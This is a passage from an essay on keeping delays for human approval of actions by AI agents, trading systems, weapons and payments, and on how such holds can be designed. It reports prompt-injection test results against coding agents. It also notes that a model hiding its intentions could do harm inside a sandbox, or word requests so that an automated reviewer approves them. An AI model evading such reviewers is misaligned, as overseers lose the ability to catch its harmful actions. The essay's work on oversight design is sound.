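Cursor, which makes a code editor with a built-in agent, went furthest. Users can still get a prompt for every command by choosing a list of permitted commands and leaving it empty (Cursor, *Run Modes*), but Cursor's cloud agents, which run on separate machines, never ask for approval. OpenAI moved more cautiously. Its default in June still sent every request to the user (Vaughan, 2026, *The End of Code Review?*), and its August option left the choice with the user (Vaughan, 2026, *Codex CLI v0.147.0*). Google launched its coding tool Antigravity in November 2025 with a recommended setup in which the agent decides when to ask before running a terminal command.

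Cursor also steered existing users towards the new mode. It added a pre-ticked box labelled "Enable Auto-review" to its approval prompts, so a user who approved one command without unticking the box changed the setting for all later ones. In *Run mode not respected*, a user named Boudreaux complained that this overrode the list of permitted commands he had chosen. A reply on Cursor's forum called the box an "intentional nudge" and accepted that it wasn't clear enough about consent.

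The timing suggests a race, but the vendors give other reasons. Gomes and McPeak, in *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review*, cite approval fatigue and add that some of Cursor's business customers had previously seen about 40 percent of their agents' actions blocked. Vorwerck (2026), in *Running auto mode in production*, writes that human oversight becomes the bottleneck once sessions last for hours or run in parallel. The vendors could also have moved at about the same time because language models had become good enough to do the checking.

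Vendors compete on safety as well as speed. Anthropic paid Trajectory Labs, an outside company, to test coding agents against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the agent reads. All 720 attempts against each of three Claude models in auto mode failed, while 5.83 percent succeeded against an OpenAI model with Auto-review. Anthropic chose to publish the comparison, and OpenAI has since updated its reviewer. Auto mode's automated check explains little of Claude's result, because only 0.09 percent of attacks succeeded without it. A published score like this gives vendors a reason to improve the detection rate, but no reason to delay actions longer.

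### Did a better safeguard replace a weaker one?

The vendors' best defence is that the prompts protected people poorly. Anthropic's check stopped far more clearly dangerous commands than its human testers did. In OpenAI's own tests, its reviewer refused 90.3 percent of invented cases where an agent went too far, for example by deleting data or weakening security. For users who had been skipping every prompt, the new default adds a safeguard. Gusto, a payroll company, adopted auto mode because tired engineers had begun to bypass permission checks entirely.

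The change may also improve the human review that remains, because a person who gets fewer requests can give each one far more attention. Trębacz and colleagues give an illustrative sample of 10,000 actions by Codex. The software let 9,280 of them run inside a sandbox without review, and the other 720 would have interrupted a user under the old system. The automated reviewer approved 713 of these and refused 7. The agent found another way to continue in 4 of the refused cases and stopped to ask the user in the other 3, so the user got 3 requests instead of 720.

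However, this defence covers error detection, not the delay, which was longest when the user was away. An agent working overnight used to stop at its first approval prompt and wait until morning. Nuro, a self-driving vehicle company, now runs agents in auto mode through the night.

In the storage example, if warnings take two hours to arrive on average, an eight-hour wait catches about 98 percent of harmful deletions and saves roughly $49 per proposal. The wait costs $40, at $5 an hour, so the net gain is about $9. This assumes that the engineer looks for warning signs in the morning before she approves the deletion. The automated check gained $44 when the danger was obvious and lost $15 when it wasn't, so an overnight wait is better than the check only in the second case.

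The automated reviewer also examines only requests to cross a boundary, such as leaving the sandbox, according to OpenAI's *Auto-review*. Trębacz and colleagues warn that a model hiding its intentions could do harm inside the sandbox or write a request that looks harmless.

Hightower (2026), who writes a newsletter on AI engineering, points out that the new default can also make a company's promises untrue. If its safety rules say "the developer approves each action", that no longer holds under the new default. The company can restore the old setting, but somebody has to notice the change first.

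### Armed forces

Firms that keep human review may lose customers, but the pressure for speed is stronger between states, because an army that waits for approval may lose soldiers. The penalty that could offset this pressure is also weaker, because states have no regulator above them that can reliably punish whoever drops review first.

American rules do not require a person to approve every strike. The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, revised in January 2023, requires weapons to allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". A commander may exercise that judgement in advance by choosing the area, the kind of target and the length of an operation. Senior officials must review most autonomous weapons before development and again before the armed forces use them, which slows a weapon's introduction but not its individual shots. The directive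 exempts some defensive systems from this review, including supervised weapons that protect ships and bases against attacks too fast or too numerous for people to handle.

In Ukraine, jamming adds to the pressure for speed. Both sides block the radio link between a drone and its operator, so developers have built drones that can follow a target by themselves for the last part of the flight. The operator still chooses the target, but once the link is gone, she can't approve or cancel the attack, and a drone that is about to run out of power can't stay in the air until the link returns.

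In early 2026, Anthropic and the Pentagon disputed who sets such limits. Anthropic's terms barred the use of its models for fully autonomous weapons and for mass surveillance of Americans. In a January AI strategy, the Pentagon had told officials that moving too slowly was a greater risk than imperfect alignment, and it wanted contracts that allowed any lawful use. Anthropic refused to remove its restrictions by the end-of-February deadline. President Trump then told federal agencies to stop using its products, and the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, declared the company a supply chain risk. In March, Anthropic challenged the designation in court.

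In terms of the two-firm game, a powerful customer had penalized the firm that kept its restriction. OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the deadline, much as a rival would in the model. But OpenAI said that its agreement also included human responsibility for the use of force, so the case isn't a simple example of one firm dropping a safeguard that the other kept. It's uncertain how much that wording protects, since the Pentagon's own rules don't require a person to approve each strike.

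Anthropic didn't rule out autonomous weapons entirely. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that they might one day be critical to national defence, but that current models were not reliable enough to power them. That objection would weaken as models became more reliable, even if the delay for human approval was still useful.

An international agreement could in principle create the missing penalty for shortening or removing human review. Government experts have discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva for about a decade under a UN treaty on conventional weapons. Their current mandate is to finish the elements of a possible agreement by the end of 2026, but the group works by consensus, so any one country can block a result. In November 2025, 156 countries voted for a UN resolution urging the group to complete its work. The United States and Russia were among the five that voted against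 it. A useful agreement would need their consent, but they are among the countries with the most to lose from slowing down.

### The speed race on stock exchanges

Economists have studied the race for speed most closely on stock exchanges. Most exchanges process orders one at a time as they arrive. When public news changes what a share is worth, the fastest trader can buy or sell at the old price before slower traders withdraw their offers. This is called latency arbitrage. *A Theory of Stock Exchange Competition and Innovation* (Budish, Lee and Shim, 2024) reports that traders now measure these races in millionths and even billionths of a second. It cites estimates that the races account for about 20 percent of trading volume.

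The trading firms are in much the same position as the two storage firms. Each pays for faster equipment because its rivals have it, and when all of them have it, none is ahead. An exchange could end the race by collecting the orders that arrive within a very short interval and processing them together, so a firm would gain nothing by getting its order in a microsecond earlier. Budish and colleagues ask why the large exchanges haven't done this.

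One reason is that exchanges make much of their money by selling speed. The average trading fee is only $0.0001 a share for each side of a trade, but the three main American exchange groups earned an estimated $675–790 million in 2015 from fast data feeds and from letting traders place computers beside the exchange's own. Budish and colleagues put the figure for 2022 at $1.3–1.5 billion, assuming 10 percent annual growth.

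Their model produces a prisoner's dilemma that works in the opposite direction to the storage firms'. A single exchange that adopted the slower design would win customers and could charge higher fees, because traders can easily send orders to whichever exchange offers the best deal. But if other exchanges copied it, competition would drive fees back down and none of them could sell speed any more, leaving them all worse off than before. The established exchanges therefore do better if they all stay fast, and the model shows that they can keep this cooperation going as long as they expect to keep competing with each other.

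Competition does not always remove delays. In this model, an exchange that deviated from the others would introduce a delay, but the exchanges' shared interest in selling speed prevents this. AI vendors may have a similar interest if they charge for computing, since an agent uses very little computing while it waits for a person.

A regulator could require every exchange to adopt the slower design. Budish and colleagues also suggest a "push" to make it worthwhile for one exchange to go first. For example, the regulator could protect the first adopter from imitation for a limited period or reduce the cost of entry. They roughly calculate that the push could be very small compared with the sums at stake.

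#### What happened to IEX's speed bump

The stock exchange IEX, which uses a coiled cable to delay orders by 350 microseconds, provides a partial test of this theory. The SEC approved it as an exchange in June 2016, although the New York Stock Exchange (NYSE) argued that the delay broke market rules and gave IEX an unfair advantage. WatersTechnology's *NYSE Proposes 350-Microsecond Speed Bump for NYSE American* reports that NYSE then proposed the same delay for one of its smaller exchanges. An analyst quoted in Markets Media's *Exchange Speed Bumps* (2017) expected other exchanges to follow.

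NYSE's copy opened in July 2017, but both exchanges were small. According to Markets Media, IEX then had about 0.6 percent of displayed liquidity (the publicly visible offers to buy and sell), and NYSE's exchange had 0.2 percent. NYSE removed its delay in 2019. IEX kept its own and has grown to a few percent of American share trading. The quick imitation fits the theory, but IEX's modest share suggests that a delay attracts fewer customers than the model predicts. This is an imperfect test, because IEX delays orders with a cable instead of using the model's batch design.

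IEX has since tried to extend the idea to options, which are contracts to buy or sell shares at a set price. Its design combines the same delay with software that cancels or reprices offers when prices differ between exchanges, according to the Yale Journal on Regulation. Citadel Securities, which handles about 30 percent of options volume (InvestmentNews, *Citadel loses SEC fight as appeals court upholds IEX options trading speedbump*, 2026), challenged the SEC's approval in court, arguing that the new exchange addressed a problem that doesn't exist. The appeals court rejected the challenge on 29 May 2026 (Bloomberg Government, *Citadel Loses Challenge to SEC Approval of New Options Exchange*, 2026), which cleared the way for IEX to open the exchange later in the year.

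So even a delay far too short for anyone to notice needed a regulator's approval and a defence in court. One large trading firm had enough at stake to pay for a lawsuit, while each ordinary investor may gain only a fraction of a cent per trade.

### Delays that have held

Some delays remain because a company would gain little by removing them or would risk losses. The vendors that automated most approvals have kept prompts for a few kinds of action. Cursor offers a setting that stops its agent from deleting files without approval, even in modes that otherwise run commands automatically. OpenAI still asks the user before Codex operates another application on her computer.

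Payments are another example. OpenAI's *Mga note ng pag-release* (2026), a page of release notes, describes a wallet introduced in November that lets a ChatGPT agent buy things. Before each payment, the user reviews the seller, the items and the total, then approves the payment by face or fingerprint. OpenAI doesn't explain why it kept this step, but liability is a likely reason, since people can dispute card payments they didn't authorise. The step also takes little time, because most people make only a few purchases a day, whereas a coding agent may run hundreds of commands.

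#### Halts that apply to everyone

A delay is easier to keep when every competitor has to observe it at the same time. During the 2010 flash crash, NYSE's own rules slowed trading in some shares while other exchanges kept trading them normally, so traders could send their orders elsewhere. They couldn't avoid the five-second pause in E-Mini futures this way, because only the CME traded that contract. In the months after the crash, regulators introduced trading halts for individual shares that apply to all exchanges.

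Under the SEC's current definition, the exchange that lists a share declares a regulatory halt for all trading venues. No exchange can win business by staying open, so none has a reason to lobby for an earlier restart on its own platform. The rule is also easy to enforce because exchanges record the time of every trade, so a forbidden one would show up immediately. Regulators would find it much harder to check whether thousands of companies make their AI agents wait, especially if each user can change the setting.

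#### The European Union's duty of oversight

The EU's AI Act tries to impose a common duty on companies. Article 14 requires them to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it safely. A company that breaks these rules can be fined up to €15 million or 3 percent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Even a €15 million fine would far exceed the penalty needed in the two-firm game if the chance of getting caught were reasonably high.

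The law is a weaker brake than one might expect from the fines. It sets no minimum time for review. It also doesn't generally require a person to approve each action, so it may be enough for someone to monitor the system and be able to stop it. The clearest exception is remote identification of people by their faces or other physical features, where two people must usually confirm a match before anyone acts on it. Lawmakers may waive this requirement for police and border authorities.

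Many agents fall outside Article 14. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) classifies an agent that screens job applicants as high-risk, whereas one that writes and deploys code normally has only transparency duties under the AI Act. The storage agent would probably be classed with the coding agents, even though its mistakes can be irreversible. According to the paper, the EU's AI Office had published no guidance specifically on agents as of early 2026.

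The EU has also postponed the duty until December 2027 for high-risk uses such as recruitment, and until August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as machinery. One practical reason was that the technical standards companies need in order to comply were late. But the European Commission had also proposed the change as part of a programme to make European companies more competitive. A government that fears losing business to other countries faces a choice like that of the two firms.

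#### Human control of nuclear weapons

Rival states have at least declared a common limit on one irreversible decision. In November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The statement is not a treaty and doesn't provide for inspections, so neither country can be sure the other will keep to it.

It may hold anyway, because neither side gains much by breaking it. Both countries have submarines that are hard to find, so each can expect some of its weapons to survive a first strike and can wait for a person's decision. A drone about to lose its radio link has no similar backup. The countries could have more reason to break it if better sensors made submarines easy to find, or if one side came to believe that a faster response would save its missiles.

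The statement covers the decision to use the weapons, but not the software that detects an attack or recommends a response. A leader could keep formal control while relying on a machine's warning because she has no time to check it. Petrov's superiors would have had roughly half an hour in 1983, and a missile from a submarine close to the coast could arrive in much less time.

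## How can a delay be designed so that it prevents harm?

Competition puts the most pressure on delays that are long and cover every action. A company can more easily keep a delay that applies to few actions and costs little while it runs, so the first task is to decide which actions need one.

### Which actions to hold

A company can start by listing what its agent can do to the outside world. Nannini and colleagues argue that companies providing agents in the EU should begin with this list rather than with the agent's internal design. For example, a customer service agent might create support tickets and pay refunds, while a recruitment agent might send rejection emails.

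The list should describe effects, not commands. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Securing Computer-Use Agents* that even a simple mouse click can confirm a destructive operation. The company can then treat each action according to how hard it is to undo, how much damage a mistake would do and when the mistake would be discovered.

| Action | Undoing a mistake | When a mistake shows | Suitable treatment |
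|---|---|---|---|
| Creating a support ticket | Easy | Within hours | No hold |
| Refunding $30 | Hard, but little is at stake | Within weeks | No hold up to a daily limit, then approval |
| Updating software on every customer's computer | Slow and expensive | Within minutes or hours | Release to a few computers first |
| Deleting a database | Impossible without a backup | Within hours, or after months | Disconnect first, delete later |
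| Rejecting a job applicant | Hard | Perhaps never | Careful review before sending |

The daily limit stops an agent that may refund $30 without approval from doing it a thousand times a day. The rejection email needs a reviewer's judgement because holding it for a week would probably reveal nothing about the applicant.

The 2026 Singapore Consensus, a report on AI safety with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, recommends a similar approach. In the report's principle on human oversight, Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) accept that people can't approve every step of a long task, and recommend human decisions at set points, chosen by an action's risk, reversibility and sensitivity. They also cite a framework from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority with four triggers for approval: high stakes, irreversibility, unusual behaviour and limits set by the user. A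 person can review other actions in batches.

The principle also lets a company relax approval once an agent has proved reliable. That works for frequent, low-stakes actions, but a good record is weak evidence about rare disasters. Even after 300 deletions without a mistake, the error rate could plausibly be as high as 1 percent. At that rate, if a mistake costs $600,000, the expected loss is $6,000 per deletion. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (Zhu and Cai, 2026) proposes widening an agent's powers only where there is also evidence that failures will be detected and that recovery is safe.

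### What happens if nobody answers

If the reviewer is away, an approval gate keeps the data and a veto window lets the deletion go ahead. The gate is safer, but in the storage example an unreviewed deletion still gains the company $45 on average, so the veto window does better when nobody is there. The company should prefer the gate once a mistake costs more than $1,900, because a 5 percent chance of losing that much cancels the expected benefit of $95.

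An overloaded reviewer creates a different problem. Suppose she receives 100 requests a day and has time to read 20. If she leaves the other 80 unanswered, the gate holds them safely, though colleagues will soon complain. If she approves all 80 unread to clear the queue, they go ahead at once. A veto window would have delayed each request for the full length of the window, giving a colleague or a program time to object.

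A company can add a minimum wait to an approval gate. The action then goes ahead only after a reviewer has approved it and the wait has ended. If nobody answers the request, it lapses.

| Reviewer | Approval gate | Veto window | Gate with a minimum wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reads the request | Judgement, and the time she takes | Judgement, and a fixed wait | Judgement, and a fixed wait |
| Is absent | Nothing happens | The action follows the wait | Nothing happens |
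| Stops reading | The action happens at once | The action follows the wait | The action follows the wait |

The combination gives the best result in every row, but it delays every harmless action that the reviewer has read and approved, so it suits serious actions for which a warning is likely to arrive during the wait. In emergencies, where doing nothing causes the harm, the safe default is to act.

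### How long to wait

The length of a hold should depend on how long mistakes take to show, not on how long a reviewer takes to click. A company can estimate this from its own records. Suppose it has taken 20 databases offline by mistake. People noticed 4 of these mistakes within an hour, 8 within a day, 10 within a week and 16 within five weeks. The last 4 came to light within a year, when the auditors arrived. (These figures are invented, and 20 cases give only a rough guide.)

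In these records, many of the later discoveries happen when the monthly accounts are run. Extending a hold from one week to two might therefore catch no more mistakes, but extending it to five weeks raises the share caught from 50 to 80 percent. The optimal-wait formula would not account for this jump.

#### Five seconds before a lethal decision

*Minutes to Seconds to Machines Running the Whole Show*, an essay from the nonprofit advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, proposes a much shorter wait of at least five seconds between a machine's recommendation to use lethal force and the attack. The rule would exclude defences against incoming munitions, such as systems that protect tanks from rockets, because they may have only milliseconds to respond. Commanders could waive the delay when operations required it, or lengthen it where civilians were nearby or the target was ambiguous.

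The group bases the figure mainly on studies of drivers who take back control from an automated car. Drivers need at least about three seconds to form even a minimal picture of their surroundings. Their understanding improves until about seven seconds, then levels off. The group takes its upper limit from combat research, in which ten-second delays in updating positions made it harder to tell friend from enemy.

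These studies are better evidence for a minimum of a few seconds than for five seconds in particular. Recognising the traffic around a car is easier than judging whether a distant vessel is hostile. The combat research is about out-of-date information rather than a pause for thought, although a moving target makes both problems worse. If understanding improves up to seven seconds, the driver studies are better evidence for seven than for five. The group keeps the wait short because an opponent without such a rule would gain an advantage.

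The group admits that a five-second minimum would not have solved the problem in the Patriot battery that shot down a British Tornado. It says the operator had under ten seconds to decide, while the British inquiry put the time at about a minute. By either estimate, a trained crew had more than five seconds and still accepted the machine's mistake. The rule would stop an operator from approving an attack before she could possibly have understood it, but it would rarely allow time for new evidence to arrive.

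#### Four days for a suspect payment

British law lets banks delay payments to counter fraud in which a criminal tricks someone into sending money from her own account, but it limits the wait. *The Payment Services Regulations 2017* normally require a bank to deliver a payment by the end of the next business day. Since October 2024, a bank has been able to take until the end of the fourth business day if it has reasonable grounds to suspect fraud by someone other than the payer. It must establish those grounds within the normal deadline and may hold the payment only as long as its enquiries require.

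In its *Guidance for firms that enables a risk-based approach to payments* (2024), the Financial Conduct Authority, which regulates payment firms, explains that a bank should release a payment as soon as it has established that the payment should go ahead, rather than hold every suspect payment until the fourth day. An unusual payment is a reason to look further, but it isn't suspicious in itself. A hold works more like a veto window than an approval gate because it gives the bank no new right to refuse. If the bank has learned nothing by the deadline, it must pay or find grounds for refusal in its ordinary terms.

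Banks have a financial reason to hold suspect payments, because they must reimburse many victims of these scams. They also have a reason to release harmless payments quickly, since they must cover any interest and charges that a hold causes. But a customer who misses an investment during the hold bears that loss herself, so the incentive to release is incomplete.

Before the rule took effect, the government estimated its net benefit at £87.7 million, according to *The Payment Services (Amendment) Regulations 2024* (2024), an opinion from the Regulatory Policy Committee (RPC), which checks such estimates. Nearly all of that was money banks would save because there would be fewer fraud victims to reimburse. The government expected between 1 in 2,500 and 1 in 400 payments to raise a possible fraud alert, but it did not quantify the harm from delaying legitimate payments. It compared the plan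 only with doing nothing, and the RPC thought it should have discussed alternatives to the three extra days.

It is too early to say whether the holds work. Frontier Economics' *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026) covers the reimbursement rules and the publication of banks' fraud figures, but not the power to delay payments. The FCA expects banks to record the reason for each hold, its length and whether the payment went through. If someone also checked which payments were fraudulent, those records could show whether four days is too long or too short.

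### What to do during the wait

A British bank may hold a payment only to make enquiries. It must normally tell the payer why it is suspicious and what it needs from her, and it may contact the police or the recipient's bank. It may also try to talk her out of the payment. A delay alone might not stop a victim who trusts the criminal, since she could send the money through another bank, but a conversation during the hold can give her a reason to change her mind.

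For an AI agent, the enquiries can begin with automated checks. Before a deletion, software could look for recent connections to the database and test whether the backup restores. It should not rely on the agent's statement that nobody uses the data, because that may be the mistake the delay is meant to catch. The company's billing records or the database's owner would be better sources.

The reviewer also needs a preview of the effects. Terraform, a widely used tool for managing cloud systems, can list everything it will create, change or destroy before making any changes. A preview for a database could show its owner, its size, when someone last wrote to it and which programs depend on it.

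Chen and colleagues warn that a check can become out of date during even a short delay before the action, and the risk is greater over five weeks. The software should therefore repeat its checks just before the deletion and cancel the approval if the results have changed.

Reviewing a whole plan can also work better than reviewing each command, as users of Claude Code reject plans far more often than single steps. But approval of a plan should cover only the targets it names. If a reviewer approves deleting three databases, the agent should have to ask again before deleting a fourth. Some systems also let the reviewer edit a request. According to Bengio and colleagues, the agent software LangChain lets reviewers approve, edit or reject each action. A reviewer who is unsure about a deletion could change it to "archive".

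#### Holding only the steps that depend on the blocked action

While one action is on hold, an agent can keep working on any steps that don't depend on that action. For example, an agent moving a company's files to a new system can keep copying and testing while the deletion of the old database waits.

Letting some of the delayed work continue makes waiting cheaper, so a longer wait becomes worthwhile. In the storage example, each hour of delay cost $5, and the best wait, 3.2 hours, caught 80 percent of harmful deletions. If 70 percent of the delayed work could continue, each hour would cost $1.50. The best wait would then be 5.6 hours and catch 94 percent, and the net gain would rise from $24 to $39.

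It is hard to know which steps are independent of the deletion. An agent might keep filling a disk because it assumes the deletion will soon free some space. Refusing the deletion would then cause a new problem, and the reviewer would feel pressure to approve it. The company can reduce this risk by requiring the agent to leave the old system working until someone approves the deletion.

### Making an action reversible instead

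An undo period can reveal mistakes that a pause before the action can't, because the action has already taken effect but the harm is not yet permanent.

Amazon's cloud service uses this approach for encryption keys, whose loss makes the data they protect unreadable. A customer who asks to delete a key has to wait between 7 and 30 days. Nobody can use the key during the wait, so any program that needs it fails while the customer can still cancel the deletion. Gmail's "undo send" is instead a short veto window, which holds a message for up to 30 seconds before sending it. It can help a sender who notices a wrong address at once, but not one who learns of the mistake from the reply.

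Bengio and colleagues describe a Google Cloud proposal for "agent undo stacks", which group an agent's actions so that someone can reverse them together. Reversing them is harder when other people have since built on the result. For example, restoring yesterday's copy of a database could erase today's orders.

Backups can make a deletion reversible, but companies often discover too late that their backups are faulty. On 31 January 2017, an engineer at GitLab, which hosts software code, confused two servers and deleted most of a production database. The regular backups had been failing, and the emails reporting this never arrived. GitLab recovered most of the data from a copy that someone had happened to make six hours earlier, but lost what its customers had added since. A company should therefore test that it can restore a backup before relying on it. It should also not let the agent delete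 the backup. It may have to limit how long it keeps personal data in backups, because privacy law can require it to erase that data.

#### Staged release

A staged release limits how much harm an action can do before people notice. CrowdStrike's faulty 2024 update crashed 8.5 million computers. If the company had sent it to 1 percent of them and waited two hours before sending it to the rest, about 85,000 would have crashed, assuming it still took 78 minutes to notice and withdraw the update. CrowdStrike has since adopted staged releases for updates of this kind.

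The first stage has to include enough computers, and last long enough, to reveal a fault. Suppose a fault crashes 1 computer in 10,000. A first stage of 1,000 computers has only about a 10 percent chance of including one that crashes, however long the company watches. A stage of 30,000 has a 95 percent chance. The company also has to choose computers that resemble the rest, since a fault that affects only old machines won't appear on new ones.

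### A hold for deleting a database

Suppose an agent proposes to delete 200 databases a year because they appear unused, and that it is wrong about 4 of them. Each database costs $200 a month to run. Losing one that people need, with no backup, costs $600,000. (All the figures are again invented.) A hold could work as follows:

1. Software checks for recent activity, makes a backup and tests it. It rejects the request if anyone has used the database in the past month.
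2. The owner receives a preview and has three days to object. If she doesn't answer, the software disconnects the database but keeps the data.
3. The database stays offline for 35 days, long enough for the monthly accounts to run. Any program that tries to connect sets off an alarm, and staff can reconnect the database within minutes.
4. A person sees the record of attempted connections and approves the deletion. If nobody answers, the data stay where they are.
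5. The company keeps the backup for 13 months, so that it covers the annual audit.

The design lets the AI take a reversible step unless someone objects within a set time, but requires a person's approval before an irreversible one. If the owner of an unused database doesn't respond, the AI can shut it down but can't delete it.

To estimate the cost, suppose that owners object to 1 of the 4 mistaken proposals and to 5 percent of the sound ones, and that the agent asks about these again after three months. Suppose also that disconnection reveals 80 percent of the remaining mistakes, as in the company's records, that the final reviewer catches none of the rest, and that the backup works 95 percent of the time.

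| Item | Calculation | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|
| Automated checks and backup test | 200 × $10 | $2,000 |
| People's time | 200 × $10 | $2,000 |
| Three more days of running the database | 200 × $20 | $4,000 |
| Storage for 35 days offline | 200 × $47 | $9,400 |
| Backup for 13 months | 200 × $26 | $5,200 |
| Unused databases kept for three more months | 10 × $600 | $6,000 |
| Brief outages when a needed database goes offline | 2.4 × $5,000 | $12,000 |
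| Outages and repairs after a mistaken deletion | 0.57 × $7,000 | $4,000 |
| Data lost for good | 0.03 × $600,000 | $18,000 |
| **Total** | | **$62,600** |

This comes to $313 per proposal, about what it costs to run one unused database for seven weeks. A careful reviewer who caught 60 percent of the mistakes but had no backup would leave the company with an expected loss of $960,000 a year. A tested backup with no review or offline period would cost the company much less, about $154,000 in total.

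Shortening the offline period to a week would save about $7,500 in storage, but if only half of the remaining mistakes came to light in that time, total costs would rise by about $21,000. The backup matters even more, because if it worked only half the time, the expected cost of lost data would rise from $18,000 to $180,000.

The plan also works only if brief outages do little harm. If a hospital disconnected a database that doctors needed only in rare emergencies, the first sign of the mistake could be a patient who received the wrong treatment. The hospital could instead leave the database readable and have the software report each use, but it would keep paying the full running cost of $200 a month.
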